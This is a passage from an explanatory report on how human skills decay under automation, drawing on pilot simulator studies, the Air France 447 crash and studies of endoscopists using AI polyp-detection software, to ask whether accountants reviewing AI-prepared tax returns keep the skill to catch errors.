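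The trainees also learned an emergency procedure. When a warning light came on, they had to switch to automatic control, read a meter and press a series of buttons that depended on the reading. They practised both tasks until they met a fixed standard, which took an average of 34 flights and 187 runs through the procedure. Five groups of five people then went without practice for one, two, three, four or six months. The other four groups rehearsed with manuals and photographs.

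Flying skill held up fairly well for two months. After three months, the group that had not practised missed its target altitude by 2,700 feet on average, compared with 868 feet at the end of training. Skill at the emergency procedure faded much sooner. People took about five times as long to complete it after one month, and 17 times as long after four. From two months on they also made mistakes. They could consult a diagram of the procedure in the cockpit once the flight had started, so they may have spent some of the extra time looking things up.

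Oddly, the six-month group flew as well as ever on two of the four measures, though it got worse on the other two. Sitterley and Berge suspected that these people had forgotten how to combine all the instruments and were just following the two that their training had stressed. If they were right, a person can do well on the numbers she watches after losing her grasp of the whole task. Chance could also explain the result, since there were only five people in a group and most of the flying measures showed no statistically significant difference between shorter and longer intervals.

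Other studies also found that people keep continuous control better than sequences of steps. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a 1960 study in which people who had learned to fly by instruments lost more of the procedures than of the control skills over four months. In a 1962 study, people who had learned a complex tracking task (following a moving target with a control) showed no decline until after the fourteenth month.

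Sitterley and Berge cite the idea that skill at following steps fades faster than skill at steering mainly because the steps are less closely connected. A pilot who is steering sees the effect of each movement at once, which shows her what to do next. A procedure gives fewer such cues, so she has to remember what comes next. Preparing a tax return is probably somewhere in between. Some steps follow from the last, as when totals have to match, but nothing on the page reminds the accountant to look for a contract that the client never sent.

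The evidence is mixed on whether complex tasks fade faster than simple ones. *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010), a study for the US Navy, summarises Army research in which soldiers retained tasks with many steps less well and quickly forgot tasks that required recalling many facts. Memory aids reduced the loss. Tatel found that people generally retained complex tasks better than simple ones, and real-world tasks better than artificial laboratory ones, though several of these differences were not statistically significant. A possible explanation is that the Army tasks were long lists of steps, while many of Tatel's complex tasks had parts that supported one another. People may also practise complex tasks for longer before researchers consider them trained.

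### Practice beyond first mastery

Overlearning is practice that continues after a trainee first does a task correctly. If she needs 20 attempts to get it right, another 20 would be 100 percent overlearning.

Gawron describes a 1971 experiment by Melnick in which 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform, with 0, 50, 100 or 200 percent overlearning (extra practice after reaching the target performance). Four weeks later, the students with 200 percent had kept more of the skill than those with none. In a 1968 study of simulated space missions, people who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much as those who had trained for 120. Gawron also quotes a 1972 review, which concluded that performance at the end of training was the main predictor of retention over any given interval.

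The benefit of extra practice may eventually fade. In a 1958 experiment with 465 students, also in Gawron's review, people who practiced a tracking task for eight hours did no better after two years than people who practiced for one hour. Eight hours is very little compared with a career, though. Tatel also tested whether the number of practice trials affected how fast people lost skill, but reported only that the results "were not illuminating".

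An accountant who prepared returns for ten years before the AI arrived has practiced far more than anyone in these experiments, so she should lose her skill more slowly than the average participant did. A colleague who had prepared returns for six months is closer to the people the researchers tested. If both now work as reviewers and have gone equally long without preparing a return unaided, the colleague could therefore have lost much more skill.

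### Do professionals forget in the same way?

Most of the evidence comes from novices trained for a few hours or days. To test whether results from students apply to astronauts, Barshi, Dempsey and colleagues compared 26 engineering students with 11 astronaut candidates and nine people with similar backgrounds. Everyone practised typing four-digit numbers, then returned six and eight months later to type a set in which half the numbers were practised and half were new.

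People still typed the practised numbers faster than new ones, even when they had to use the other hand or when the numbers appeared as letters that they had to translate into digits. They had therefore retained something specific to those numbers for months. This does not show how much skill they had lost, because the comparison is with new numbers, not with performance at the end of training. They had also done some practice at six months, before the test at eight.

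The astronaut candidates and similar recruits did consistently better than the students, and the two groups responded differently when the task became more demanding. Barshi and colleagues concluded that student results could not predict how crew members would perform under load. This is a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory decay rates to professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals forget more slowly.

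Evidence from real emergencies is scarcer and harder to interpret. In 1997 the Progress cargo spacecraft hit the Russian space station Mir and punctured its hull. The crew's last formal training had been four months earlier, and Barshi lists this gap as one of several causes. The Boeing trainees' handling of the emergency procedure got sharply worse after the same interval, but one accident with several causes cannot confirm that result.

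Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and the Royal Netherlands Air Force surveyed 132 helicopter crew members who had learned to escape from a helicopter that has crashed into water (Bottenheft, Oprins and colleagues, 2019: *Self-Assessed Preferred Retraining Intervals of Helicopter Underwater Egress Training (HUET)*). They asked the crew members how well they thought they had kept the skill. Maritime crews repeat the course every year and other crews every three years.

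Maritime crew members rated their knowledge and confidence lower the longer it had been since their last course, but the other respondents' ratings showed no such relationship. Bottenheft and colleagues point out that they measured opinions, not performance, and that confidence can rise without competence. The other respondents may have kept their skills, or they may not have noticed losing them. For the accountant's firm, the survey is mostly a reason not to rely on her own judgment of whether she could still prepare a return.

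### People who still see the work every day

Most retention studies test people who have stopped doing a task altogether. But the accountant still uses part of her old skill when she reviews returns, so we need to ask which part.

Partial use seems to help when it involves doing the task. About a tenth of Tatel's accuracy results came from people who had some chance to perform the task during the retention interval. They lost about 0.06 standard deviations less skill per month than people who had no chance, a large difference given an average monthly loss of 0.08. There was no clear benefit for speed.

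Gawron describes a 1967 study of 176 military pilots, some of whom flew as part of their duties while others flew only to stay proficient. The pilots who flew only for proficiency had more deficiencies in every phase of flight, and those who had done so for two years or more did worse than those who had done so for less time. The pilots were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If flying less caused the difference, occasional practice slowed the loss of skill but did not stop it.

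All of these people were still performing the task, while the accountant only reads the result. Barshi describes a principle from training research that practice on one task carries over to another only as far as the two require the same mental steps. Reviewing requires her to know the tax categories, the thresholds and what a normal return looks like, so she should keep that knowledge. The skills most likely to fade are the ones reviewing doesn't require, such as deciding which documents she needs and choosing a category before the AI has suggested one.

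This loss is easy to miss because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. Suppose the accountant needs two abilities to prepare a return, knowing the rules and working out unaided which rule applies. If she starts at 95 percent on each, she prepares about 90 percent of returns correctly (0.95 × 0.95). After a year of reviewing, she still knows the rules at 95 percent, but the second ability has dropped to 70 percent. Working alone, she would now get only about 67 percent right. Nothing in her daily work reveals the drop as long as the AI chooses the rule.

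It is also possible that reviewing speeds up the loss. Tatel describes two traditional explanations of forgetting. In one, memories weaken when people don't use them, so an accountant who sees tax returns every day should lose her skill more slowly. In the other, new skills interfere with old ones, so her habit of starting from the AI's answer and looking for faults may get in the way when she has to prepare a return from scratch.

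A direct test of whether reviewing preserves skill would need three groups of accountants with the same training: one that keeps preparing returns, one that stops working on returns, and one that only reviews the AI's returns. After six months, all three would prepare returns without the AI. If the reviewers did about as well as the group that kept preparing returns, reviewing had preserved their skill. If they did about as badly as the group that stopped, reviewing had hidden the loss of skill without preventing it.

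## What has automation done to airline pilots' skills?

Airline pilots come closer to that experiment than most professionals. They learn to fly by hand, then spend most of their careers supervising automation, though some still fly by hand far more than others. Researchers can test them in a simulator with the automation off and measure how far they stray from the correct path. But researchers can't assign some pilots to ten years of hand-flying and others to ten years of monitoring, so they compare pilots whose careers already differ.

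### Does long experience protect a pilot?

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from an airline that flew mostly short routes. Their commercial flying experience ranged from 500 to nearly 18,000 hours, and all of them had just passed a two-day licence check.

Ebbatson then gave them a harder flight, with one engine dead and no autopilot, automatic throttle or flight director (a display that shows a pilot which way to steer). They had to slow down, follow a landing system's radio beams towards the runway through cloud and a crosswind, and climb away when they reached the minimum height without seeing the ground. The simulator recorded how closely they kept to the beams and their target speed, and how they moved the controls. Examiners rated 78 percent of the pilots as good and 22 percent as tolerable but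 weak. A second examiner independently graded 16 of the flights and agreed on 15.

A pilot's total flying hours did not predict any of these measures, but the number of approaches flown by hand in the past month, which ranged from none to ten, predicted how steadily the pilot held speed. The correlation was −0.44 after adjusting for total hours, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control. Ebbatson notes that poor speed control is a factor in many fatal accidents.

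Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than long experience of hand-flying. Recent hand-flown approaches correlated with twelve measures, while hours on older, less automated aircraft correlated with only six. But Ebbatson appears to have used a one-tailed test for recent practice, which looks for an effect in only one direction and is easier to pass, and a two-tailed test for long experience. Under the two-tailed test, recent practice would correlate with only five measures. With about 70 measures tested, three or four would pass by chance. The strongest correlation for recent practice is with speed. It is also the only remaining correlation for either kind of experience that concerns how the aircraft flew, since the others concern how the pilot moved the controls.

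Pilots also have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off. The pilots Ebbatson interviewed described a "catch 22" in which hand-flying risked letting the aircraft stray outside its limits, and avoiding it risked losing the skill. Pilots who fly well by hand have less to fear from switching the autopilot off, so skill may lead to more practice as well as result from it.

Pilots have less say over the difference in practice between long-haul and short-haul work. *Flying the Needles* (2016) describes an experiment with 126 pilots picked at random from one European airline:

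| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Each pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, even though the long-haul captains had the most total experience. Whether pilots flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their accuracy better than any other factor. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) analysed the same flights again in *Stirring the Pot*. Their figures show that long-haul pilots strayed roughly twice as far from the landing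 beams as short-haul pilots between 1,000 and 270 feet, the most demanding stretch.

The long-haul pilots all flew the Airbus A340, while the short-haul pilots all flew the much lighter A320, so some of the gap between the groups may come from the aircraft. Airbus designed the two planes to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues accept that pilots cannot fly both by hand in exactly the same way.

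Ebbatson's pilots all flew the same type of aircraft, so that objection does not apply to the link between practice and speed control. Random selection in the Airbus experiment makes it less likely that pilots who were keener on hand-flying explain the whole result. Each study therefore offsets the other's main weakness. The evidence is even stronger that long experience offers little protection. Ebbatson found no benefit from total hours, and rank, which goes with hours, made only a minor difference in the Airbus experiment.

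Long-haul pilots also flew differently, with about 47 percent tending to leave small sideways deviations uncorrected, compared with 35 percent of short-haul pilots. Haslbeck and colleagues suggest that hand-flying takes more mental effort for pilots who are out of practice, so they try to limit that effort.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues in the same research programme, compared the two extremes, long-haul captains and short-haul first officers. In the simulator, 7 of 27 captains and 2 of 30 first officers broke the limits for a licence test, although all the pilots had four simulator sessions a year. A gap that wide would turn up by chance about 7 percent of the time, but the groups' average deviations differed much more clearly. These pilots probably overlap with the 126, so the study is not separate confirmation.

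### Steering the aircraft and knowing where it is

These experiments mostly measure how precisely a pilot steers. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) also tested the thinking that goes with steering. Its 16 participants were Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. All of them said they used to get plenty of practice flying on basic instruments and navigating by radio beacon. Only two still practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, and none still practised navigating by beacon, because the flight computer does it.

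The first three rows of the table cover the descent towards the airport, which the pilots flew by hand on basic instruments. The other rows cover a flight they had to navigate without the flight computer.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Stay on the assigned course | 1 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Hold the assigned speed | 7 of 48 |
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
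| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the approach | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot navigated without any of the errors that Casner and colleagues counted. The others still knew how to work the equipment, since nearly all of them tuned the beacon and reached it. They made their errors when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Inside Science quoted Casner as saying of this skill, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

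Steering had a weak spot too, and again it was speed. After abandoning an approach, the pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds without the flight director and only 2 of 32 with it. (The text of the paper describes this difference the other way round, but those are the counts in its table.)

The researchers also switched off the system that warns crews about faulty instruments, without telling the pilots, and then made instruments fail. In 47 of 48 cases the pilot remarked that something was wrong, but pilots identified the fault less often. When one altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots compared it with another altimeter. Seven of those 11 strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did all five who made no comparison. In the last failure, a blocked sensor system made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen of the 16 pilots let the aircraft get close to a stall, where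 the wings no longer produce enough lift, and half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

This is the closest the pilot studies come to the accountant's job of catching errors. The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd, probably because they could see two readings disagree. The accountant may not get that cue if the AI has made the rest of the return agree with its mistake.

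Casner and colleagues asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. While navigating, the pilots were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time with the flight computer and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skill if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose it if their minds wander.

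Some pilots may instead be more easily distracted and have always navigated worse. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how well the same 16 pilots navigated when they were new. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who still navigate by beacon, so some of the errors may be due to a difficult test at an unfamiliar airport. Still, the broad pattern fits the earlier experiments with novices, who kept their control skills much longer than their knowledge of procedures.

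Pilots' opinions of their own manual skills are not always reliable. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes 30 airline pilots who believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but then flew five basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard required for a US airline licence. Yet 77 percent of Ebbatson's pilots said that flying automated aircraft had made their manual skills worse. Pilots can therefore notice a decline in their skills and still overestimate how good they are.

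Simulator results may also exaggerate the problem on real flights. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes examined pilots' voluntary reports to NASA of unstable approaches they had flown by hand, and found no significant difference between pilots of traditional and advanced cockpits. But pilots choose what to report, and calculating an error rate would require knowing how many approaches each group flew by hand.

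### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its report three years later.

According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were flying the aircraft. One made control inputs that destabilised its path. Neither connected the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it, and the copilot who was not flying was late to notice that the aircraft was leaving its path.

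The aircraft then stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never realized the aircraft was stalling, so they did not perform the maneuver that would have ended the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first bad readings. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* reports that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and the pilots never mentioned it.

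In this accident, weak handling and lost awareness made each other worse. The crew needed to know that the speed readings were false to choose the right inputs. Their wrong inputs then caused a stall, a second emergency that they also had to understand. As with the two nuclear valves, an analyst who treated the two failures as unrelated would greatly underestimate the chance of this accident.

In BEA's sequence of events, automation plays a part only in the first link, where the speed readings led the autopilot to disconnect and the control mode to change. Every later link is something the crew did or failed to do, and none attributes this to skill lost over years of automated flying. The report does discuss manual handling in its analysis of pilot training, and its 41 recommendations include some on training, simulators and cockpit design. Flying's *The Final Chapter* summarises the causes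 as almost all associated with "crew training and expectations". A pilot may never have had enough training in hand-flying at high altitude, which would be closer to never-skilling than to skill decay.

One accident also cannot show how often crews fail in this way, and accident reports over-represent the crews who do. Airspeed readings had failed temporarily on other A330s and A340s in cruise, often enough for BEA to study those events as a group. Ebbatson mentions another A330 whose flight computers malfunctioned in cruise in 2008 and pitched it sharply nose down. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and Australian investigators praised their flying.

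Casner's simulator test gave 16 ordinary professional pilots a similar failure of every airspeed reading. Nearly all of them came close to a stall, which suggests that the problem was not limited to one crew. But 15 of the 16 eventually diagnosed the false readings, and they may have been expecting trouble because they were in a simulator.

### From the cockpit to the AI reviewer

A firm could find the pilots' record reassuring. After decades of automation, most of the pilots in Ebbatson's study still flew well with a failed engine and no autopilot, and those in Casner's study mostly kept to their assigned course and altitude when flying by hand.

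However, airlines select pilots carefully, regulators test them, and both require regular training. A pilot with four evenly spaced simulator sessions a year is on average about six weeks from the last one, while the accountant may go two years without preparing a return unaided. Pilots who fall below standard must improve or stop flying, so studies of active airline pilots miss the worst cases. In an office without such checks, the people who have lost the most skill keep working. For both reasons, the decline measured in pilots is probably smaller than the decline in ordinary office work.

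Pilots kept their steering skills best, but these have no equivalent in checking tax returns. The skills they lost were closer to the accountant's work, such as keeping track of a case, noticing a missing step and working out which of two figures is wrong. The finding that cognitive skills fade more than manual ones is therefore the most relevant to AI oversight, though it is based on only 16 pilots.

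The accountant has more time than the Air France crew had, and she can look up a rule or ask a colleague. The simulator tasks were rare emergencies, often with several systems out at once, so pilots' failure rates on them are not estimates of how often a reviewer would miss an ordinary mistake.

Much also depends on what an overseer does between failures. Long-haul pilots still land an aircraft a few times a month, and the pilots in Casner's study still watch the computer navigate. An accountant who reads returns closely may be more engaged than a pilot cruising over the Atlantic, while one who approves them in batches may be less engaged.

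If skill depends mainly on recent practice, the age of a deployment is only a rough proxy for how much overseers have practiced lately. An overseer who does the task by hand twice a week could stay at the same level for years, while one who stops entirely could decline from the first month. The studies of pilots cannot show how this decline progresses. A long-haul captain who has flown three landings a month for ten years may have settled at a lower level long ago or may still be getting worse.

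All of these researchers compared different pilots, each tested at a single point in their career. The results fit the idea that automation erodes skill, but pilots who ended up with little practice may have differed from the others before automation could affect them. Age is a particular problem, because long-haul captains are older as well as less practised. Ebbatson proposed following the same pilots as they moved from older aircraft to highly automated ones, and testing their manual flying at intervals. That would show whether each pilot got worse and how quickly. To show that automation was the reason, researchers would also have to test pilots who stayed on the older aircraft over the same period.

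## What happened to endoscopists after AI was introduced?

Researchers have run a study close to the before-and-after one Ebbatson proposed, but with endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the camera's video and puts a box around anything that resembles a growth. The doctor still carries out the whole examination, so much less is automated than in the accountant's case.

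The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The detection rate is not a miss rate, because nobody knows how many of the other patients had an adenoma. Converting a lower detection rate into a higher error probability therefore requires assuming how many did.

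### Before and after in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. The centres installed detection software in late November and December 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the roughly three months before installation with AI-free colonoscopies done in the roughly three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

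The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' sex, age and symptoms, the odds of such a finding were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

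After AI was introduced, the doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the large or more abnormal ones most likely to become cancer. They found an average of 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, as well as six cancers before and eight after. If they were missing more adenomas, these were probably mostly small ones. But advanced adenomas are so rare that the data are also consistent with a true fall of nearly half in how often doctors found them.

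The drop was very uneven across the four centres. (The second column of rates comes from subtracting each centre's earlier counts from its totals.)

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
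| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The decline also varied across doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 men, a change small enough to be chance. Most doctors got worse and only four improved, but each did an average of only about 42 unaided colonoscopies before the software arrived and 34 after. With so few procedures, a doctor's rate could easily move by 10 points without any change in skill. Anyone monitoring individual overseers would face the same problem.

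### Other explanations for the drop

The centres and doctors with the highest rates fell furthest, as we would expect from regression to the mean. Someone who did unusually well in one period, partly through luck, will tend to do less well in the next. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large falls at the two best centres. It explains the overall drop less easily, because good and bad luck in the first period should have roughly cancelled out across the 19 doctors. Regression to the mean could account for the whole drop only if the doctors had been lucky as a group in that period.

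A more serious possibility is that a change in the patients caused the drop. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including 734 with AI. More of the patients examined without AI in the second period were men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that this makes the drop more striking. However, these patients were also younger (a median age of 59, down from 62), and age matters much more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 15 percent of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, so a shift in age within either group could still have affected the result. They also did not know why more than a third of the patients had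 come for a colonoscopy.

Doing nearly twice as many examinations in about the same time could also have made the doctors hurry. Checking this would require data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out, but the researchers had none. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) regards this as an important gap. She adds that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

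On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below their rate of 28.4 percent before they had any AI. If the patients had changed, or the doctors were rushing, we would expect lower rates both with and without AI, and the AI to make up some of the difference. We would expect the same pattern if the software had made the doctors less careful in general. A group of similar centres that did not adopt AI in those months could have separated these explanations, but the study had none. The drop is therefore decent evidence that something changed in Poland that winter, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the change.

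### A lost skill or a new habit

If AI caused the decline, skill decay is an unlikely explanation. The doctors had decades of experience, and three months is a short time for their skills to fade. They also still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, whereas the accountant stopped preparing returns altogether. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors had come to rely on the software, and so were less focused and felt less responsible when it was off. This would be the kind of change in habit that Grover described.

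Some laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience as they watched 29 colonoscopy videos, once with the software and once without. With the software on, people's eyes travelled a shorter distance, and they mistook normal bowel lining for a growth more often. The software spotted growths faster than people did but did not make people any faster. A doctor who learns to scan less of the screen because the software marks growths with a box could keep that habit when the software is off. The experiment did not test this, because it measured people's eyes only during each viewing and not after months of use. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support,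 which suggests that expecting help can affect detection, as well as the boxes themselves.

Interviews with doctors fit this account less well. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists who had used detection software. Early-career doctors relied on it most and often responded to every alert. Mid-career doctors treated it as a safety net and learned to ignore its false alarms. Late-career doctors mostly found it distracting and stopped using it. None of the 13 said they relied on it alone. On this evidence, the Polish doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years of experience, should have been among the least likely to let the software replace their own vigilance. However, people may rely on a tool more than they realise, and the software in Poland came on whether or not the doctor wanted it.

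### Why exposed doctors can make AI look better

Budzyń and colleagues draw a further conclusion about the randomised trials that made detection software popular. They cite a meta-analysis of 20 such trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that the same doctors perform both the aided and the unaided examinations in a trial. If using AI on some days makes them worse on the others, then the unaided examinations are no longer a fair picture of care without AI. Let $A$ be the detection rate with AI, $U_1$ the unaided rate of doctors who have never used it, and $U_2$ the unaided rate of doctors who have. The trial measures $A - U_2$, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the software wants to know $A - U_1$. The trial overstates the benefit by

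$$(A - U_2) - (A - U_1) = U_1 - U_2$$

In the Polish figures, $A$ is 25.3, $U_1$ is 28.4 and $U_2$ is 22.4. AI appears to help by 2.9 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but to hurt by 3.1 points compared with the months before it was introduced.

If the unaided rate had fallen by six points in all 20 trials, that would account for nearly three-quarters of the 8.1-point benefit. The rate probably did not fall that much in every trial, since many of the doctors may have been new to the software and had little time to pick up bad habits. Zhou thinks the hypothesis is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors doing the unaided examinations had already been using AI. The argument also depends on AI having caused the Polish drop. If a change in the patients caused it instead, the fair comparison is within the same months, because comparing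 with the past would be misleading.

Researchers could use existing data to test whether doctors become less careful as a trial goes on. If they do, the detection rate in the unaided group should fall from the first month to the last, and the apparent benefit of AI should grow. The same problem can arise outside medicine. If an accountancy firm's staff have lost skill since it bought an AI a year ago, comparing returns prepared with and without the AI would overstate the AI's benefit.

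### What happened when Norwegian doctors gave the software back

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied the same doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and six had done more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

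The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp 5 millimetres or larger. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, whether or not it is an adenoma, so doctors could count polyps without waiting for laboratory results.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After giving up AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
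| 6 experienced | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse than before and three did better. Their odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, so the study can't exclude a moderate loss of skill, but it gives no sign of one.

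Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided performance, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any harm to the Norwegians' vigilance may have worn off once the boxes no longer appeared. Such a recovery would fit a habit better than a lost skill, since lost skills don't usually return without practice, though these doctors were practicing all the time.

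The timing also matters when planning for an AI outage. The Norwegian figure for the last phase is an average over months of work, so it would barely reflect a dip in the first few days. The Polish design comes closer to measuring how well the accountant would do on the day her system fails.

Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which may also help explain why the two results differ. Any extra growths that the Polish doctors missed were probably mostly small, and the Norwegian measure would have left out the smallest. There is also reason to be cautious about the experienced group, because the software did not help them even while they had it. They may have taken little notice of it, and so had little to lose when it was removed. The less experienced doctors had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase than in the first, which could have hidden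 a loss of skill.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

A larger study reached the opposite conclusion from the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre put detection software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors also worked with and without AI. The researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 patients with similar characteristics, selected by matching, who were examined without it.

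They tracked performance with a cumulative sum. In the simplest version, with a target rate of 25 percent, each examination that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to a doctor's running total, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total stays level for a doctor who is exactly on target and climbs for one who does better. The researchers split the doctors by their detection rates before AI arrived into high detectors (25 percent or more) and low detectors (under 25 percent).

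The Japanese endoscopists' unaided performance did not decline over the three years. High detectors got better at unaided examinations, while low detectors showed no significant change. In Poland, the centres with the highest detection rates had fallen furthest, so the two countries' results differ most for the best performers. Because the Japanese high detectors were selected for their good earlier rates, regression to the mean should have lowered their later rates, which makes their improvement a little more convincing.

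It is less clear that AI had anything to do with the improvement. Three years is a long time for doctors to get better by themselves, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the centre had no doctors who worked without AI throughout. If ordinary experience was improving their unaided performance while AI was eroding it, the two could have cancelled out. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study reassuring but notes that its research team included developers of the software. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as strongest among less experienced endoscopists, which is a mistake, as every doctor in that study was experienced.)

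### An argument about cancers

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out a result in the same Japanese data that Okumura and colleagues had not stressed. Doctors working without AI had found more of the growths that matter most, including adenomas over 5 millimetres, high-grade adenomas (whose cells are close to cancerous) and cancers. The figures for invasive cancer were 1.8 percent without AI and 0.7 percent with it. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny, harmless growths.

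Okumura's group wrote in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small, with 16 cancers in the aided group and 31 in the unaided group, and 72 high-grade adenomas against 79. The cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, and the group thought AI was unlikely to help with lesions that large. They attributed the gap to some unmeasured difference between the patients.

The counts support the reply's argument more strongly than was claimed in the reply. If each group had 2,356 patients, 79 high-grade adenomas would be 3.4 percent, but the reply gives 4.6 percent. The percentages make more sense as shares of all the growths each group found. Doctors using AI find more small growths, so the same number of dangerous ones is a smaller share. Per patient, high-grade adenomas were almost equally common in the two groups. Cancers were still about twice as common in the unaided group. Chance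 alone would produce a gap that large roughly 3 times in 100, and neither side has a firm explanation for it.

This dispute matters less for the question of deskilling than it first appears to, because it is about the difference between what doctors find with the AI on and what they find with it off in the same years. If Henry and East are right, the unaided examinations were the better ones. They do make a useful point about measurement. The detection rate predicts later cancers probably because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel, and software that adds many tiny adenomas can raise the rate without any extra care. Unaided detection rates are therefore a better guide to a doctor's vigilance than aided ones.

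### Doctors who learned with AI

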